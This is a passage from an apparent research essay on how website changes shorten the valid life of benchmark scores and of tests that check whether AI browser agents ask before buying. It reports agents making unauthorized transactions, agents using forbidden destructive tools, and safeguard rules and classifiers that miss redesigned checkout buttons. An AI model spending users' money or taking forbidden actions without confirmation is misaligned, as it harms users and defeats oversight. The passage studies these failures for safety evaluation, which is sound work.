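| A feature or workflow has changed | 11 changed paths in three months, probably among 542 tasks | may no longer hold |
| The site has closed | no separate count | no longer relevant |
| The site blocks automated visitors | 43 of 643 WebVoyager tasks and 20 of 300 in Online-Mind2Web | unknown until a retest is possible |

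The clearest case of changed data is the 13 mismatched answers in *WebFovea*. The tasks come from WebRetriever, a 2026 benchmark in which the agent looks up one checkable value on a live site, such as a consumer price index. Some answers did not match because the data had been updated, and an agent that finds the new value has made no mistake. Some did not match because of a difference in definition, such as global warming potential over 20 years instead of 100. *WebFovea* suggests storing a dated screenshot with each answer, which would show later whether the data had changed or the definitions differed.

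The same advice applies to safeguard tests, because a screenshot of the checkout page captures changes in appearance that a saved copy of the markup can miss.

Changes to features and workflows matter most for safeguards, but the evidence for how often they happen is poor. The 11 changed paths in Mind2Web-Live imply a half-life of about eight years if they came from 542 tasks. Some of the 7 expired tasks probably also lost a feature, and counting those would shorten the half-life toward five years. Xue and colleagues' figure of two years also includes other kinds of loss. All these figures come from tasks on a wide mix of sites, and we may learn little about shops from a change in the steps to reach a movie listing.

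Closed sites probably account for only a small share of lost tasks. Pan and colleagues list site closure as one reason tasks become obsolete but don't count how many were lost that way. About two-thirds of the vanished web pages in the Pew Research Center's sample were on sites that still worked, and the popular sites in these benchmarks are presumably less likely to close than most. If our shop closed, its result would drop out of the tester's average, which could then shift even if the agent and the remaining checkouts stayed the same.

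Counting blocked sites as lost makes a half-life look too short, since the checkout behind the block may not have changed, but leaving them out may make it look too long, because a shop that adds bot detection might rework its checkout at the same time. A check that stops a test server may also let the user's own agent through if that agent works inside the person's browser, with a normal login and few requests.

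### Repairs, replacements and versions

Several teams now maintain their task sets, which keeps the sets useful but can hide how many tasks are lost. Xue and colleagues promise to replace any Online-Mind2Web task that becomes outdated or infeasible with a new one of similar difficulty, so the set will always have 300 tasks, however many have been replaced. A dated log of the replacements, with a reason for each, would be better evidence than any of the counts above because it would give a separate rate for each cause. *Back to Basics* notes that Online-Mind2Web has no published list of impossible tasks, which is why its researchers removed only blocked sites.

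Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, try to avoid the problem through the design of their benchmark, KNOWS. In its 110 tasks, an agent gathers information from the live web and turns it into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. They aimed for tasks whose answers don't depend on the date and are available on more than one site. The benchmark still has 23 web addresses and 20 tasks that rely on data from particular sites, and they have committed to checking these by hand regularly. If a change makes a task much harder or impossible, they will update or replace the task, log the change as a new version and archive the old one. They modeled this policy on that of Mind2Web 2, a benchmark in which agents search many sites and combine what they find.

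An archived version lets other researchers interpret an old score but not repeat the test, because the live sites have changed. Likewise, a tester can keep the exact list of shops and instructions from a safeguard test on September 1 but can't rerun the test on the shops as they were that day.

*PersonaTrail*'s checking procedure would be the most informative if its results were public. The set contains 2,524 tasks on 317 websites, and its developers check them before each round of evaluation. They first replay several recorded visits for each task, without a language model. If at least three visits reach the page where they originally ended, the developers keep the task. If not, they give a language model the correct target and have it try to complete the task by any route. If a task fails both checks, they either give it a new target, such as a product still on sale, or add it to a published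 list of exclusions.

The two checks distinguish tasks whose path has changed from tasks that have become impossible. Suppose that 100 tasks go through a round, 20 fail the replay, and the model completes 15 of those. The share with a changed path or worse is 20%, and the share that has become impossible is at most 5%. If the previous round was six months earlier, the half-lives are 19 months and about seven years. Publishing such figures regularly would answer much of the question left open by the gap between Pan and colleagues' 12% and Xue and colleagues' 47%. The developers plan to publish the list of excluded tasks with each version. Unless the list also includes the tasks that failed only the replay, readers will be able to calculate only the second half-life.

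Regular checks would also show when tasks fail. A count taken after a year shows only that a task failed at some point during that year. The half-life is the same whether 96 tasks expired steadily or in one burst of redesigns, although a tester would want to respond differently. For WebVoyager the dates are even less certain, because teams published their removals whenever they had a new agent to report.

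*Emergence WebVoyager* recommends that maintainers formally remove impossible tasks and recalculate all earlier scores without them, so that every agent is scored on the same tasks. This rule would be a bad one for safeguard tests. If an agent once placed an order without asking the user, and the shop has since closed, deleting the case would improve the agent's record and remove evidence of how it behaves on that kind of page.

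### Tasks that stop at the cart

The main reason to be cautious about applying these half-lives to safeguards is that most of the tasks end before the agent does anything hard to undo. Pan and colleagues deliberately left out every process that requires a login, personal information or an irreversible action. WebVoyager has tasks that ask an agent to "book" a hotel, but *Emergence WebVoyager* concludes that the intention is often just to find one, and rewrites the instruction to match.

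One of Pan and colleagues' tasks gets close to a purchase. It asks the agent to find the game Dota 2 in Steam, an online game store, and add all of its downloadable extras to the cart. The evaluator recognizes success by the path to one button in the markup:

`//*[@id="dlc_purchase_action"]/div[2]/a/span`

This extraction rule depends on both an id and a position. Interface updates make such rules obsolete, so Pan and colleagues prefer to recognize a step by the page's address when they can. But adding an item to a cart often leaves the address unchanged, and clicking "Pay" can too. The steps closest to a purchase may therefore be the hardest to monitor automatically.

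The task ends at the cart, so if Steam replaced its entire payment process, the task would still be valid and no attrition count would include the change. But the check would fail if Steam renamed that id, even with the same payment process.

Many tasks also depend very little on the site they name. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that searches Google, opens one result and looks for the answer there without otherwise using the site. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. A site could redesign its menus, filters and forms without affecting tasks like these. In the original WebVoyager, an agent can also switch to another website if the first one doesn't work, so a task may still be solvable when the intended site has become unusable. Someone testing whether an agent asks before buying from a particular shop can't switch to another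 site.

Blocking is probably also more common at the point of purchase than these counts suggest. *Back to Basics* does not count CAPTCHAs that appear when an agent tries to log in or create an account, since its tasks may not need an account, but buying something often requires one. An agent might browse the shoe shop, put the shoes in the cart, and meet its first CAPTCHA at the login page just before payment. The task "find the running shoes and add them to the cart" would count as working, but a tester could no longer find out whether the agent asks before it clicks "Place order".

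## Holding the agent fixed while the web changes

Counting lost tasks shows how websites have changed, but not how well an unchanged agent now performs on them. Three experiments come closer to measuring this by keeping the agent's side constant. One reuses an agent's finished answers, another a recording of its actions, and the last the agent itself. The choice matters because a stored answer can go out of date within weeks while the agent that wrote it works as well as before.

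### Scoring the same answers three times

*EverydayBench* has 77 tasks, such as finding a bag under $75 that suits a full day of backpacking. Many bags would qualify, so the tasks have no stored answers. The agent submits its choice with the web pages that support it. When scoring, a judging model, GPT-5.4, opens those pages and checks the agent's claims against them. Ordinary code checks anything that can be verified from the submission alone, such as whether the costs add up. The judging model then rates each part of the work from 1 to 5, and the weighted average is converted to a percentage.

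The researchers kept one set of outputs for all 77 tasks and scored it three times:

| Days since the first scoring | Mean score | Loss per day since the previous scoring | Half-life at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.98% | | |
| 20 | 63.01% | 0.45% | 5 months |
| 30 | 61.42% | 0.26% | 9 months |

The daily loss, λ, is calculated as before from the share of the score that remained. If the score had kept falling 0.45% a day, the last measurement would have been 60.2%, so a single exponential curve fits the three scores badly. Inconsistency in the judging model probably doesn't explain the 1.2-point gap, because when it scored another fixed set of outputs five times, its averages stayed between 85.52% and 86.26%. Still, three measurements are very few for describing a curve.

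A mixture of claims would produce a loss that slows over time. Prices and available dates change within days, while a claim about a museum's address may hold for years. The score also can't fall below 20%, because the judging model gives each part of a valid submission at least 1 out of 5, and some parts don't depend on the web at all. If only the score above 20% can decay, the first 20 days imply a half-life of three and a half months instead of five. After that the score would level off, much like the change curves of individual web pages.

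Some of the loss may also come from pages the judging model could not open. Claims on those pages count as unverified, not false, but the model can still take the missing evidence into account in its rating.

The half-life would also be different for a pass or fail result. A task passes if it scores at least 85% and no part rates below 3. Across the 19 main combinations of agent and model, 31.7% of runs passed at that cutoff, 18.4% would have passed at 90%, and 7.4% at 95%. If every run lost 7.6 points in a month, as the stored outputs did on average, only the roughly 13% that began above about 92.6% would still pass. The pass rate would more than halve in 30 days, although the mean score would fall by only 11%. If instead a fifth of the runs lost about 40 points each and the rest lost none, the pass rate would fall only to about 26%.

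### An expired output and a changed ability

The researchers also ran three agents based on OpenAI's Codex twice, 30 days apart, and scored each run soon after it finished. The scores showed no systematic decline.

Suppose that on September 1 a user asks for running shoes under $80, and the agent recommends a $75 pair and cites the shop's page. By September 20 the shop has raised the price to $90. The judging model now marks the stored answer down because the page no longer supports it. If the user asks the same agent again that day, it reads the new price and recommends another pair. The first answer is out of date, but the agent's ability to find shoes under $80 has not changed.

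A stored answer contains facts about the web on one day, while the agent looks up the facts each time. Safeguards can work either way. The rule `//button[@id="place-order"]` is a stored answer that records where the payment button was on the day a developer wrote the rule, so it can go out of date, as a stored price can. A model that reads each page and decides whether the next click spends money is using an ability rather than a stored answer. A tester's recorded click path is also a stored answer, even when the safeguard under test isn't.

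If an agent asked before buying on September 1 and the shop later changes its site, the record of that test is still accurate, but the prediction that the agent would ask today may no longer be true. That prediction is about the agent's ability, so the fresh runs are the better comparison for a model-based safeguard, and the 11% loss from the stored outputs would be the wrong figure to apply to it.

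The fresh runs are still weak evidence that abilities last, because they cover only three agents and one month. If workflows have a half-life of two years, the shorter of the estimates from lost Mind2Web tasks, the workflow would have changed for only about two of the 77 tasks in 30 days. Even if the agents had failed both, the average would have fallen by less than two points.

These agents probably also depended little on page layout. They worked in containers that apparently had internet access but no browser, so they searched and read pages without clicking through them. We therefore can't tell from their results whether a new checkout would confuse an agent that had to use it. On a sample of 25 tasks, *EverydayBench* reports that giving an agent a browser made little difference, with an average score of 78.4 against 77.4 for search alone.

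Keeping an agent fixed for a month is also difficult. While the researchers were collecting the runs for one Anthropic model, its agent software, Claude Code, went from version 2.1.305 to 2.1.311. If an update between the two dates improves an agent, the improvement can hide a loss caused by changes to the web. The researchers also repeated any attempt that timed out or crashed until they had a clean run, which could hide the fact that a site had become harder to use.

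### Replaying recorded tool calls

Removing the model avoids that problem. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that call outside tools, such as databases, weather services and legal archives, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They first had an agent pursue goals on live tool servers and recorded each call with its result. Later, software repeated the calls and compared the new results with the old ones.

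They replayed 246 recordings, at most three for each of 100 servers. Of the 1,326 calls, 938 completed. Another 320 failed for unknown reasons, 40 lacked credentials or files they needed, and 28 would have gone to servers that can change data, which the researchers never replayed. Among the 938 completed calls,

- 33% returned exactly the recorded result;
- 67% succeeded but returned something different;
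- 0.4%, or four calls, broke because the tool's interface had changed or the data it needed had vanished.

The breakage figure could be much too low. If all 320 unexplained failures were permanent breakage, the rate would be 26%. Kamiński and colleagues retried each failed call only once, so they couldn't tell permanent breakage from a temporary fault. In an earlier run they lost nine of ten Wikipedia recordings because their own simultaneous requests triggered the site's rate limit. For the main test they therefore sent each server only one request at a time.

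These results aren't enough to calculate a half-life, because the researchers don't report how long after recording they replayed the calls. The half-life of an identical result would be about four days if the gap was a week, 19 days if it was 30 days, and 56 days if it was 90 days. The researchers also didn't replay the calls immediately after recording them, so some of the 67% may have differed from the start, as some pages in the hourly crawl did between simultaneous requests.

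The share of calls that returned identical results also varies widely by subject. It was 90% of 29 calls for software development servers, 58% of 74 for financial servers, and 19% of 47 for scientific and health servers. Legal servers account for 46% of all calls, and many of them come from one publisher's set of servers for different countries. Some servers in that set always returned identical results, while others almost never did. Laws rarely change that fast, so the second group may have put something variable in every response, such as the order of the search results. Without the legal servers, the identical share rises from 33% to about 38%.

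### Tool servers and web pages

Most of the differences are like a price cut on the product page, where the tool still does the same job but the data have changed. Among completed calls, changed results outnumbered attributable breakage by more than 150 to 1. If every unexplained failure is counted as breakage, the ratio falls to about 2 to 1, so the experiment leaves it very uncertain how often tools change in ways that matter to an agent.

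The comparison with websites is also loose because a tool server publishes its interface for software to use. Suppose our shop offers a tool called "place_order" that requires a product number and a size. If the developers add a required field for color, calls that omit it will fail with an error. On the website, the developers can relabel the payment button or move it to another page without causing an error.

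A safeguard can also use the tool's name. The rule "ask the user before any call to place_order" keeps working through any redesign of the website because it doesn't depend on recognizing a button. It would fail if the shop added a second tool, "quick_order", that charges a stored card.

To compare agents fairly, Kamiński and colleagues run them against recorded results instead of live servers, so an agent's score doesn't depend on the day of the test. But a call with no match in the recording returns an error, so an agent that finds a valid new route fails. A recorded shopping site would have the same limit.

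The benchmark measures one behavior related to safeguards, which is whether the agent uses a destructive tool that the task forbids. The agent had access to such a tool in 8,496 runs and used it in 75 (0.9%). All these runs used recorded results, so the rate doesn't show how the behavior changes over time. Replaying calls to servers that can place orders or delete records would have been more relevant, but doing that safely requires a test copy of the server.

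### Six versions of the same three sites

Ishmam and Marino keep the agent itself and change the website around it. Their experiment has five steps:

1. They build a Wikipedia-style encyclopedia, a BBC-style news site and a shop with about 1.18 million products originally taken from Amazon.
2. They give each site six interfaces. Five imitate periods of web design, based on archived pages, and use the HTML of their time. The sixth is a plain interface that represents no period.
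3. They write 231 goals, such as ordering a pair of jeans in size M that is at least 60% cotton, and pair each goal with all six versions. This makes 1,386 tasks.
4. They run the same agent on every version. The data and the right answers stay the same, so a difference in success comes from the interface or from chance.
5. Code checks the agent's final answer for all but two goals, which need a judging model. The researchers compare the success rates on the best and worst versions.

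The versions are far apart in time, and unevenly so:

| Version | Encyclopedia | News | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2001 | 2000s | 2000 |
| 2 | 2002 | 2004 | 2005 |
| 3 | 2003–04 | 2008 | 2010 |
| 4 | 2005–22 | 2016 | 2015 |
| 5 | 2023–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
| 6 | plain | plain | plain |

The changes affect layout and navigation as well as color and fonts. The oldest encyclopedia has its search box at the bottom of the page. On the 2024 news site, the agent must click an icon before it can type a search. The first three shops put product details on separate pages, while the next two put them in tabs on one page, and the 2025 shop also shows pop-up advertisements. A page in the 2025 shop has about 25 buttons on average, compared with 7 in the 2005 shop, so an agent has more to choose from when looking for the right one.

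The old pages are reconstructions. Ishmam and Marino didn't find individual article pages from the 2001 Wikipedia, for example, so they based the design on its main page. They compared the reconstructions with archived screenshots and measured features such as the number of style rules and the use of tables for layout. These features changed from version to version in the same direction as on the real web, so the sites are plausible imitations but not exact copies.

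### Screenshots, text and training

Some agents read a page's HTML. Others read the accessibility tree, a simplified description of the page that browsers also provide to screen readers. A visual agent can work from a plain screenshot or one marked with a numbered label on each clickable element.

The table gives success rates in percent for two small models from Alibaba. Qwen-3 VL 8B can read images, and Qwen-3 4B reads only text. Each figure covers 103 test goals with three attempts at each:

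| Model and input | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, HTML | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, accessibility tree | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, marked screenshots | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B, accessibility tree, no extra training | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| The same, trained on v1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
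| The same, trained on v1 to v5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

With marked screenshots, the larger model's success rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.4%. With text, its success rate varied by only 7 to 8 points. Part of that smaller range is probably due to chance. If each attempt independently had a 24% chance of success, the best and worst of six equally difficult versions would typically differ by about six points.

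Performance also does not decline steadily from older versions to newer ones. With HTML, the model did best on the oldest version, whose code is simple, and worst on the version from the 2020s. With marked screenshots, it did worst on the oldest. Moving from the first version to the fifth would lower the HTML agent's score by 7 points and raise the screenshot agent's by nearly 12. A redesign can therefore make a site easier for one agent and harder for another.

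Another visual agent, Google's Gemma-3 12B, was less sensitive. Its overall success with marked screenshots was almost the same, 11.0% against 11.9%, but varied by only 7.4 points across versions. One agent's results are therefore a poor guide to how another will perform after the same redesign.

People succeeded on 97.1% of the goals in every version, which suggests that the tasks are about equally hard across versions. The exact tie is partly due to the method. Each participant first tried a task on one randomly chosen version, and only the failed and more challenging tasks were then tested on all six. The test would have missed a task that seemed easy on the first version but that people would have failed on another.

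Training had the largest effect on how well agents coped with change. To train an agent on one version, Ishmam and Marino had it imitate successful runs by OpenAI's GPT-5 on that version. Training Qwen-3 4B on version 1, the oldest, raised its success rate there by only one percentage point. The trained agent's success rate fell with each later version, from 23.0% on version 1 to 9.7% on version 5, where the untrained model reached 18.8%. Training on versions 1 to 5 raised success on all of them to about 31%, and the agent reached 29.7% on version 6, which it had never seen.

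Training an agent heavily on today's most popular checkout pages could therefore make it less reliable after the next redesign, much as Zheng and colleagues' checking models did worse on unfamiliar kinds of site. Variety in the training pages seems to matter at least as much as their number.

These agents are much weaker than the ones people now use. The researchers chose small open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, because they needed the weights to train them. GPT-5 completed 757 of the 768 training tasks across all six versions, which suggests that a stronger model can handle even large changes in design. But it had a human-refined plan and the desired outcome for each task. Without the human refinement, it succeeded on 60% to 70% of a small subset, depending on the version.

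The experiment also can't give a half-life for the agent's success rate. A fall from 23.0% to 9.7% over the roughly 24 years between the first and fifth versions would imply a half-life of 19 years, but only if the rate were constant. In the imitation of Wikipedia, the first two versions are a year apart and a single version covers 2005 to 2022, so an agent trained on the 2001 site would have met most of the changes in a few redesigns. Measuring the change in success at one redesign is more useful. For the agent with marked screenshots, going from version 4 to version 5 cut success by a third. To turn that into a rate, a tester would need to know how often such redesigns happen.

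### What a test on one version can guarantee

Ishmam and Marino add a simple theory of when results carry over to a new version. Let $L_v(\theta)$ be the average loss of an agent $\theta$ on version $v$, where a higher loss means that it imitates the successful runs less well. They define the discrepancy between two versions, $\mathrm{disc}(u,v)$, as the largest difference in average loss that any agent under consideration shows between them. The loss on a new version $u$ then satisfies

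$$L_u(\theta) \le \min_{v}\,\{L_v(\theta) + \mathrm{disc}(u,v)\},$$

where the minimum runs over the versions used in training. An agent will do well on a new version if it does well on an old one that is similar in its effect on agents.

The same inequality holds if the loss is the share of purchases in which the agent fails to ask for confirmation. If that share is 2% at the shop's current checkout, and the discrepancy between the current checkout and the new one is 5 percentage points, the agent will fail to ask in at most 7% of purchases at the new one. But the researchers note that the discrepancy can't be estimated without data from the new version, so a tester can't use this bound to postpone testing the new checkout.

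Another of their results concerns how many versions to use. If $k$ versions come at random from all the versions an agent might meet, and each supplies $M$ samples, the gap between the measured loss and the expected loss on a fresh version is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no larger than

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4|\Theta|/\delta)}{2kM}} + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4|\Theta|/\delta)}{2k}}.$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible loss and $|\Theta|$ is the number of agents under consideration. The first term shrinks as the total number of samples grows, but the second shrinks only as the number of versions grows.

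For a tester with one fixed agent, $|\Theta|$ is 1, and $B$ is 1 if each run either passes or fails. At 95% confidence, the second term for a single shop is 1.48. A failure rate can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no guarantee about a different design, whether the tester does twenty runs at that shop or a thousand. With 50 shops, the second term falls to 0.21. This margin is still wide because the formula assumes the worst case, but it shows why running the shoe errand at more shops is more useful than repeating it at one. Ishmam and Marino call the random choice of versions an idealization, since real versions of a site follow one another.

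### An order without a question

The shop in *TimeWarp* includes a consequential step. Some tasks tell the agent to place an order and report the confirmation code that the site then shows. The test rewards the agent for completing the purchase and doesn't check whether it asked first.

An agent that asked for confirmation would fail these tasks, because a message to the user ends the attempt and counts as the final answer. If it wrote "Shall I place this order?", it would have no confirmation code to report and would score zero. An agent could therefore have a high success rate on these tasks without ever asking for confirmation.

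With modest changes, the same sites could be used to test a safeguard. The test would have to let the agent continue after the user replies, and record whether it asked for confirmation before placing the order. Running this on all six versions would show how the share of confirmed purchases changes with the interface while the agent, products and instructions stay the same. The test would need a stronger agent than those in the table, because an agent that fails most of its tasks may seldom reach the order button.

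## Whether a changed page changes a safeguard's result

A shop can change its website every week without affecting whether an agent asks before buying. The half-life of a safeguard result therefore depends on how often the site changes and what share of those changes would alter the result. No one seems to have measured that share, but it can be split into parts that are easier to estimate.

### From a site change to a different verdict

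A change to a site makes an old safeguard result wrong only if all of these things happen:

- The change reaches the consequential step. It alters the page or control where the agent spends the money, or creates a new place to spend it.
- The safeguard's response is no longer the right one. It may respond differently to the new page, or respond as before when the right answer has changed.
- The difference is large enough to alter the verdict, for example from pass to fail.

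If λ is the rate at which the site changes, the effective hazard rate of the test result is

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda \times p_{\text{reach}} \times p_{\text{respond}} \times p_{\text{verdict}}.$$

Each probability applies only to the changes that met the conditions before it. The formula assumes that changes arrive at a constant rate and that each has the same chance of doing harm.

In an example with invented numbers, the shoe shop releases two changes a month. One in ten reaches the checkout, a fifth of those make the safeguard's response wrong, and half of the changes that make it wrong also alter the verdict. Then λ_eff is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02 a month, and the half-life is about 35 months. The half-life for any change to the site is ten or eleven days.

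Errors in the three probabilities multiply. If the true values were all twice as high, the half-life would be about four months, and if they were all half as high, it would be 23 years. The probabilities also have to match what λ counts. A tester who counts only changes to the checkout would use a λ of 0.2 and set $p_{\text{reach}}$ to 1, which gives the same answer. If a crawl counted every changed byte, λ would be far higher and $p_{\text{reach}}$ far lower.

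The chance that a changed page changes the test result depends on the pass mark as well as the page. Suppose a redesign lowers the chance that the agent asks from nearly 100% to 95%. If the tester requires it to ask in all twenty runs, the agent will fail the test 64% of the time. If eighteen out of twenty is enough, it will fail about 8% of the time.

### Four changes at the checkout

Suppose the shop raises the price of the shoes from $75 to $95. The button is the same and asking is still the right response, so the old result holds unless the safeguard requires the agent to ask only above a set amount, say $80. In that case, the agent was right not to ask at $75, and the tester has never seen whether it asks above $80.

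Next, the developers rename the classes on the page's elements. The page looks and reads as before, so the result holds for a safeguard that works from screenshots. It probably also holds for the text-only checking models that Zheng and colleagues trained. These models receive the accessibility tree and a snippet of the button's HTML, which would normally include its class, so their input changes, but the button's label stays the same. The result doesn't hold for a fixed rule that finds the button by its old class.

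The shop then merges its "Review order" and "Place order" steps into a single "Buy now" button on the product page. Clicking it charges a stored card. The old result no longer applies because the step it covered is gone, but the safeguard may still work. Zheng and colleagues found that models often rated a "Checkout" button as high-risk when clicking it only opened the next page, apparently because they relied on the button's wording and didn't understand what the site would do. A model like that would probably stop at "Buy now" too, but it might not if the shop had labeled the button "Continue".

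Finally, the checkout offers a free trial of the shop's delivery club. At the time of the evaluation, the trial ended automatically after 30 days, and the tester marked the agent correct for starting it without asking. Now the trial renews at $9 a month unless the user cancels. The button still reads "Start free trial", and the only difference on the page is a sentence of small print. If the agent does the same thing now, it commits the user to a payment without asking, which should be marked as a failure.

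This last change also makes the test's answer key out of date. Zheng and colleagues' annotators sometimes learned an action's consequences only after carrying it out, and could then revise its risk label. A tester who only compares screenshots of the checkout could easily miss the new sentence. A crawl would record the new sentence as a tiny edit, while renaming the classes could change hundreds of lines of HTML.

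### Tests on unseen websites

The closest measured substitute for a redesigned website is one that the safeguard has never seen. Zheng and colleagues' WebGuard dataset allows this comparison. Annotators spent up to an hour on each site, starting from its home page. They recorded actions that change something, such as posting a review or adding an item to a cart, and labeled each by risk. Reviewers then checked the labels. The dataset has 4,939 actions across 22 domains, although the counts for the three risk labels add up to 4,956.

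The researchers trained checking models on 1,982 actions from 115 sites and tested them on the rest. The table shows recall for high-risk actions, meaning the share of them that the model labeled high-risk. The trained models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, one using screenshots and the other text:

| Test set | Actions | Sites | Screenshots, before training | Screenshots, trained | Text, trained |
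|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New actions on sites partly seen in training | 495 | 102 | 20.2% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| Unseen sites in familiar domains | 650 | 35 | 21.1% | 90.2% | 87.0% |
| Unseen sites with little traffic | 143 | 15 | 14.0% | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| Unseen domains (social and entertainment) | 1,669 | 39 | 22.3% | 66.8% | 68.8% |

Recall was slightly higher on unseen sites in familiar domains than on the sites from training. The percentages suggest that each of those two sets had only about 120 high-risk actions, so chance could explain the difference. On unseen domains, recall was 15 or 16 points lower than on familiar sites, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain.

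These figures give a rough value for the product of the last two probabilities in the formula. If a redesigned checkout is like a page from an unseen site in a familiar domain, the screenshot model will miss its payment button about 10% of the time, which happens to match the invented example (0.2 × 0.5). If the redesign is more like a move to an unseen domain, the figure is 33%, and the half-life in the example falls from 35 months to about ten.

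The 10% may be too high for a typical redesign. Zheng and colleagues didn't test the same button before and after a change, and a button that was easy to recognize on the old page will often be easy to recognize on the new one. Their measure is also strict, because a user can set the agent to pause at low-risk actions too, and it would then still stop at an order button that the model had wrongly labeled low-risk.

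But recall doesn't count unnecessary questions. The models often rated intermediate steps in a passport application as high-risk, although only the final "Submit" button had a lasting effect. If our shop split its checkout into more pages, a safeguard that did the same might ask more often without missing any purchase. Its result would change only if the evaluation penalized unnecessary questions.

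### When a redesign is a bigger change than a new site

A redesign is usually a smaller change than a move to another site. A redesigned shop keeps its products, language and terms of sale, and often much of its wording. It may also use the same e-commerce platform as other shops the safeguard already handles. If it replaces an unusual checkout with a common one, the redesign could even make the safeguard more reliable.

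This reasoning fails in at least three situations, one of which is a change of workflow. An unfamiliar shop with an ordinary cart and a "Place order" button may be easier for a safeguard to handle than a familiar shop that has just added one-click buying.

A redesign can also change the result of a safeguard fitted to the old page, such as one that relies on a stored element id or was trained heavily on that shop's site. Its old result depended partly on details that the redesign removes. A new site would also lack those details, but there the tester would expect to test from scratch.

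The third is a design that no site used when the safeguard was trained. WebGuard's unseen sites date from about the same time as its training sites, so they probably share many design conventions. A checkout built two years later may not share them. Ishmam and Marino's agent trained only on the oldest designs did worse on later ones. WebGuard's 90% on unseen sites is therefore a better guide to the next few months than to the next few years.

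### Published scores for browser agents

OpenAI has published confirmation scores for its agents since January 2025. The figures here all come from OpenAI, so they tell us nothing about how well agents from Anthropic or Google perform:

| System card | Published | Financial transactions | All confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | not given separately | 92% |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 100% | 91.0% |
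| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 98% | 93% |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced what it calls a "new improved version" of the test, so its scores can't be compared with those from 2025, and the table doesn't show a trend over the whole period. OpenAI also says the ChatGPT agent's 91.0% is an underestimate, because many of the recorded failures were mistakes in the evaluation.

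Confirmations matter because agents make errors without them. Before OpenAI added safeguards to Operator, it ran the model on 100 typical requests and found 13 errors, including an email sent to the wrong person. Five were at least somewhat irreversible or possibly severe. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk by about 90%. If a changed page stopped the agent from asking for confirmation, most of that benefit would be lost on that page.

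OpenAI also reports how often its agents refuse tasks they shouldn't attempt. Operator refused high-risk tasks such as banking transactions 94% of the time on a synthetic test set. The ChatGPT agent refused tasks such as account transfers 89% of the time. An agent can often recognize these tasks from the user's request before it opens any page, so refusals probably depend less on page design than confirmations do.

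None of the confirmation scores comes with a list of websites or a test date, and the only date given is the card's. OpenAI also normally runs its evaluations offline. Readers therefore can't check whether the pages used in a test still resemble the live sites.

The closest thing to a retest is the original Operator model's two scores, 92% in January 2025 and 90.8% in the July card. OpenAI doesn't establish that the two tests were the same. If they were, and each used about 607 tasks, chance alone could explain the difference. The cards for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 list identical scores for GPT-5.2 Thinking, so OpenAI either reused the scores or reran the test and got the same rounded results. Even a rerun, if done offline, would not test the effect of changes to live websites.

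The published scores show how much the choice of test matters. In OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, the smaller model Luna asked for confirmation in 100% of financial transactions, after rounding. In the harder workplace test OpenAI reported with GPT-6 Astra, Luna made unauthorized transactions 5.3% of the time, even with the confirmation policy switched on. Another version, Terra, scored 98% on the first test and made unauthorized transactions 4.6% of the time in the second. The tests differ in their instructions and scoring as well as their screens, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of page changes alone. But a near-perfect score on one set of pages doesn't guarantee the same on another.

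The safeguard can also change while the model stays the same. OpenAI can quickly update its written confirmation policy, and developers who use the model through its API can write their own. OpenAI's scores may not apply to the developers' policies.

### Repeated tests on live sites

No published study appears to have repeated the same safeguard evaluation on live websites over time. Ishmam and Marino call this kind of repeated testing "essentially, impractical" for measuring how well agents do their tasks, and add that the right answers can change as the data changes.

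Their argument is weaker for safeguards. Whether an agent should ask before it pays doesn't depend on today's price, so the right answer usually lasts, although the free trial shows that it can change. The tester can also intercept the final click, so the test doesn't need a real purchase. Blocked visits and the wait remain serious problems. At the half-life in the invented example, each monthly test of 50 shops would find about one changed result.

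Two papers from 2026 repeat measurements in related settings. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) models a firm that tests its agent in batches and then stops. If $P_T$ is the variance of the estimate after the last batch and $q$ is the variance that each further week adds, the variance after $h$ weeks is

$$P_T + qh.$$

The standard deviation for the share of critical failures is 1.9 percentage points after four weeks, 2.4 after eight and 2.9 after twelve. These figures imply that $P_T$ is about 1.2 and $q$ about 0.6, in squared percentage points. After two weeks, the uncertainty added since the last test therefore equals the uncertainty that remained right after it. The paper recommends calculating $q$ from movements that the firm's own change log doesn't explain. For a browser agent, these would include the effects of both website changes and users making different requests.

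*ProbeID* (2026) replays the same script on 16 live Model Context Protocol tool servers over 77 days. Excluding differences caused by the study's own test software, the same seven tools gave changed responses in every replay from day 22 to day 77. Most of the drift had therefore begun by day 22, which fits poorly with a constant hazard rate. One recommendation tool for Amazon's cloud services kept changing, and its difference score rose from 0.10 after a day to the maximum of 1.00 on day 55.

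All the servers reported the same version number throughout. A tester who relied on version numbers to detect changes would have missed all these differences. Websites usually don't give visitors a version number, so a tester has to look at the checkout itself.

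## From rates of change to a retest interval

Search engineers have long had to decide how often to refetch a page, given how often it changes, and their formulas also work for safeguard tests. Refetching a page corrects the crawler's stored copy, but rerunning a safeguard evaluation corrects only the record of whether the safeguard works. The retest interval therefore limits how long a failure can go unnoticed, and the safeguard stays broken after that until someone repairs it.

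### Freshness between two tests

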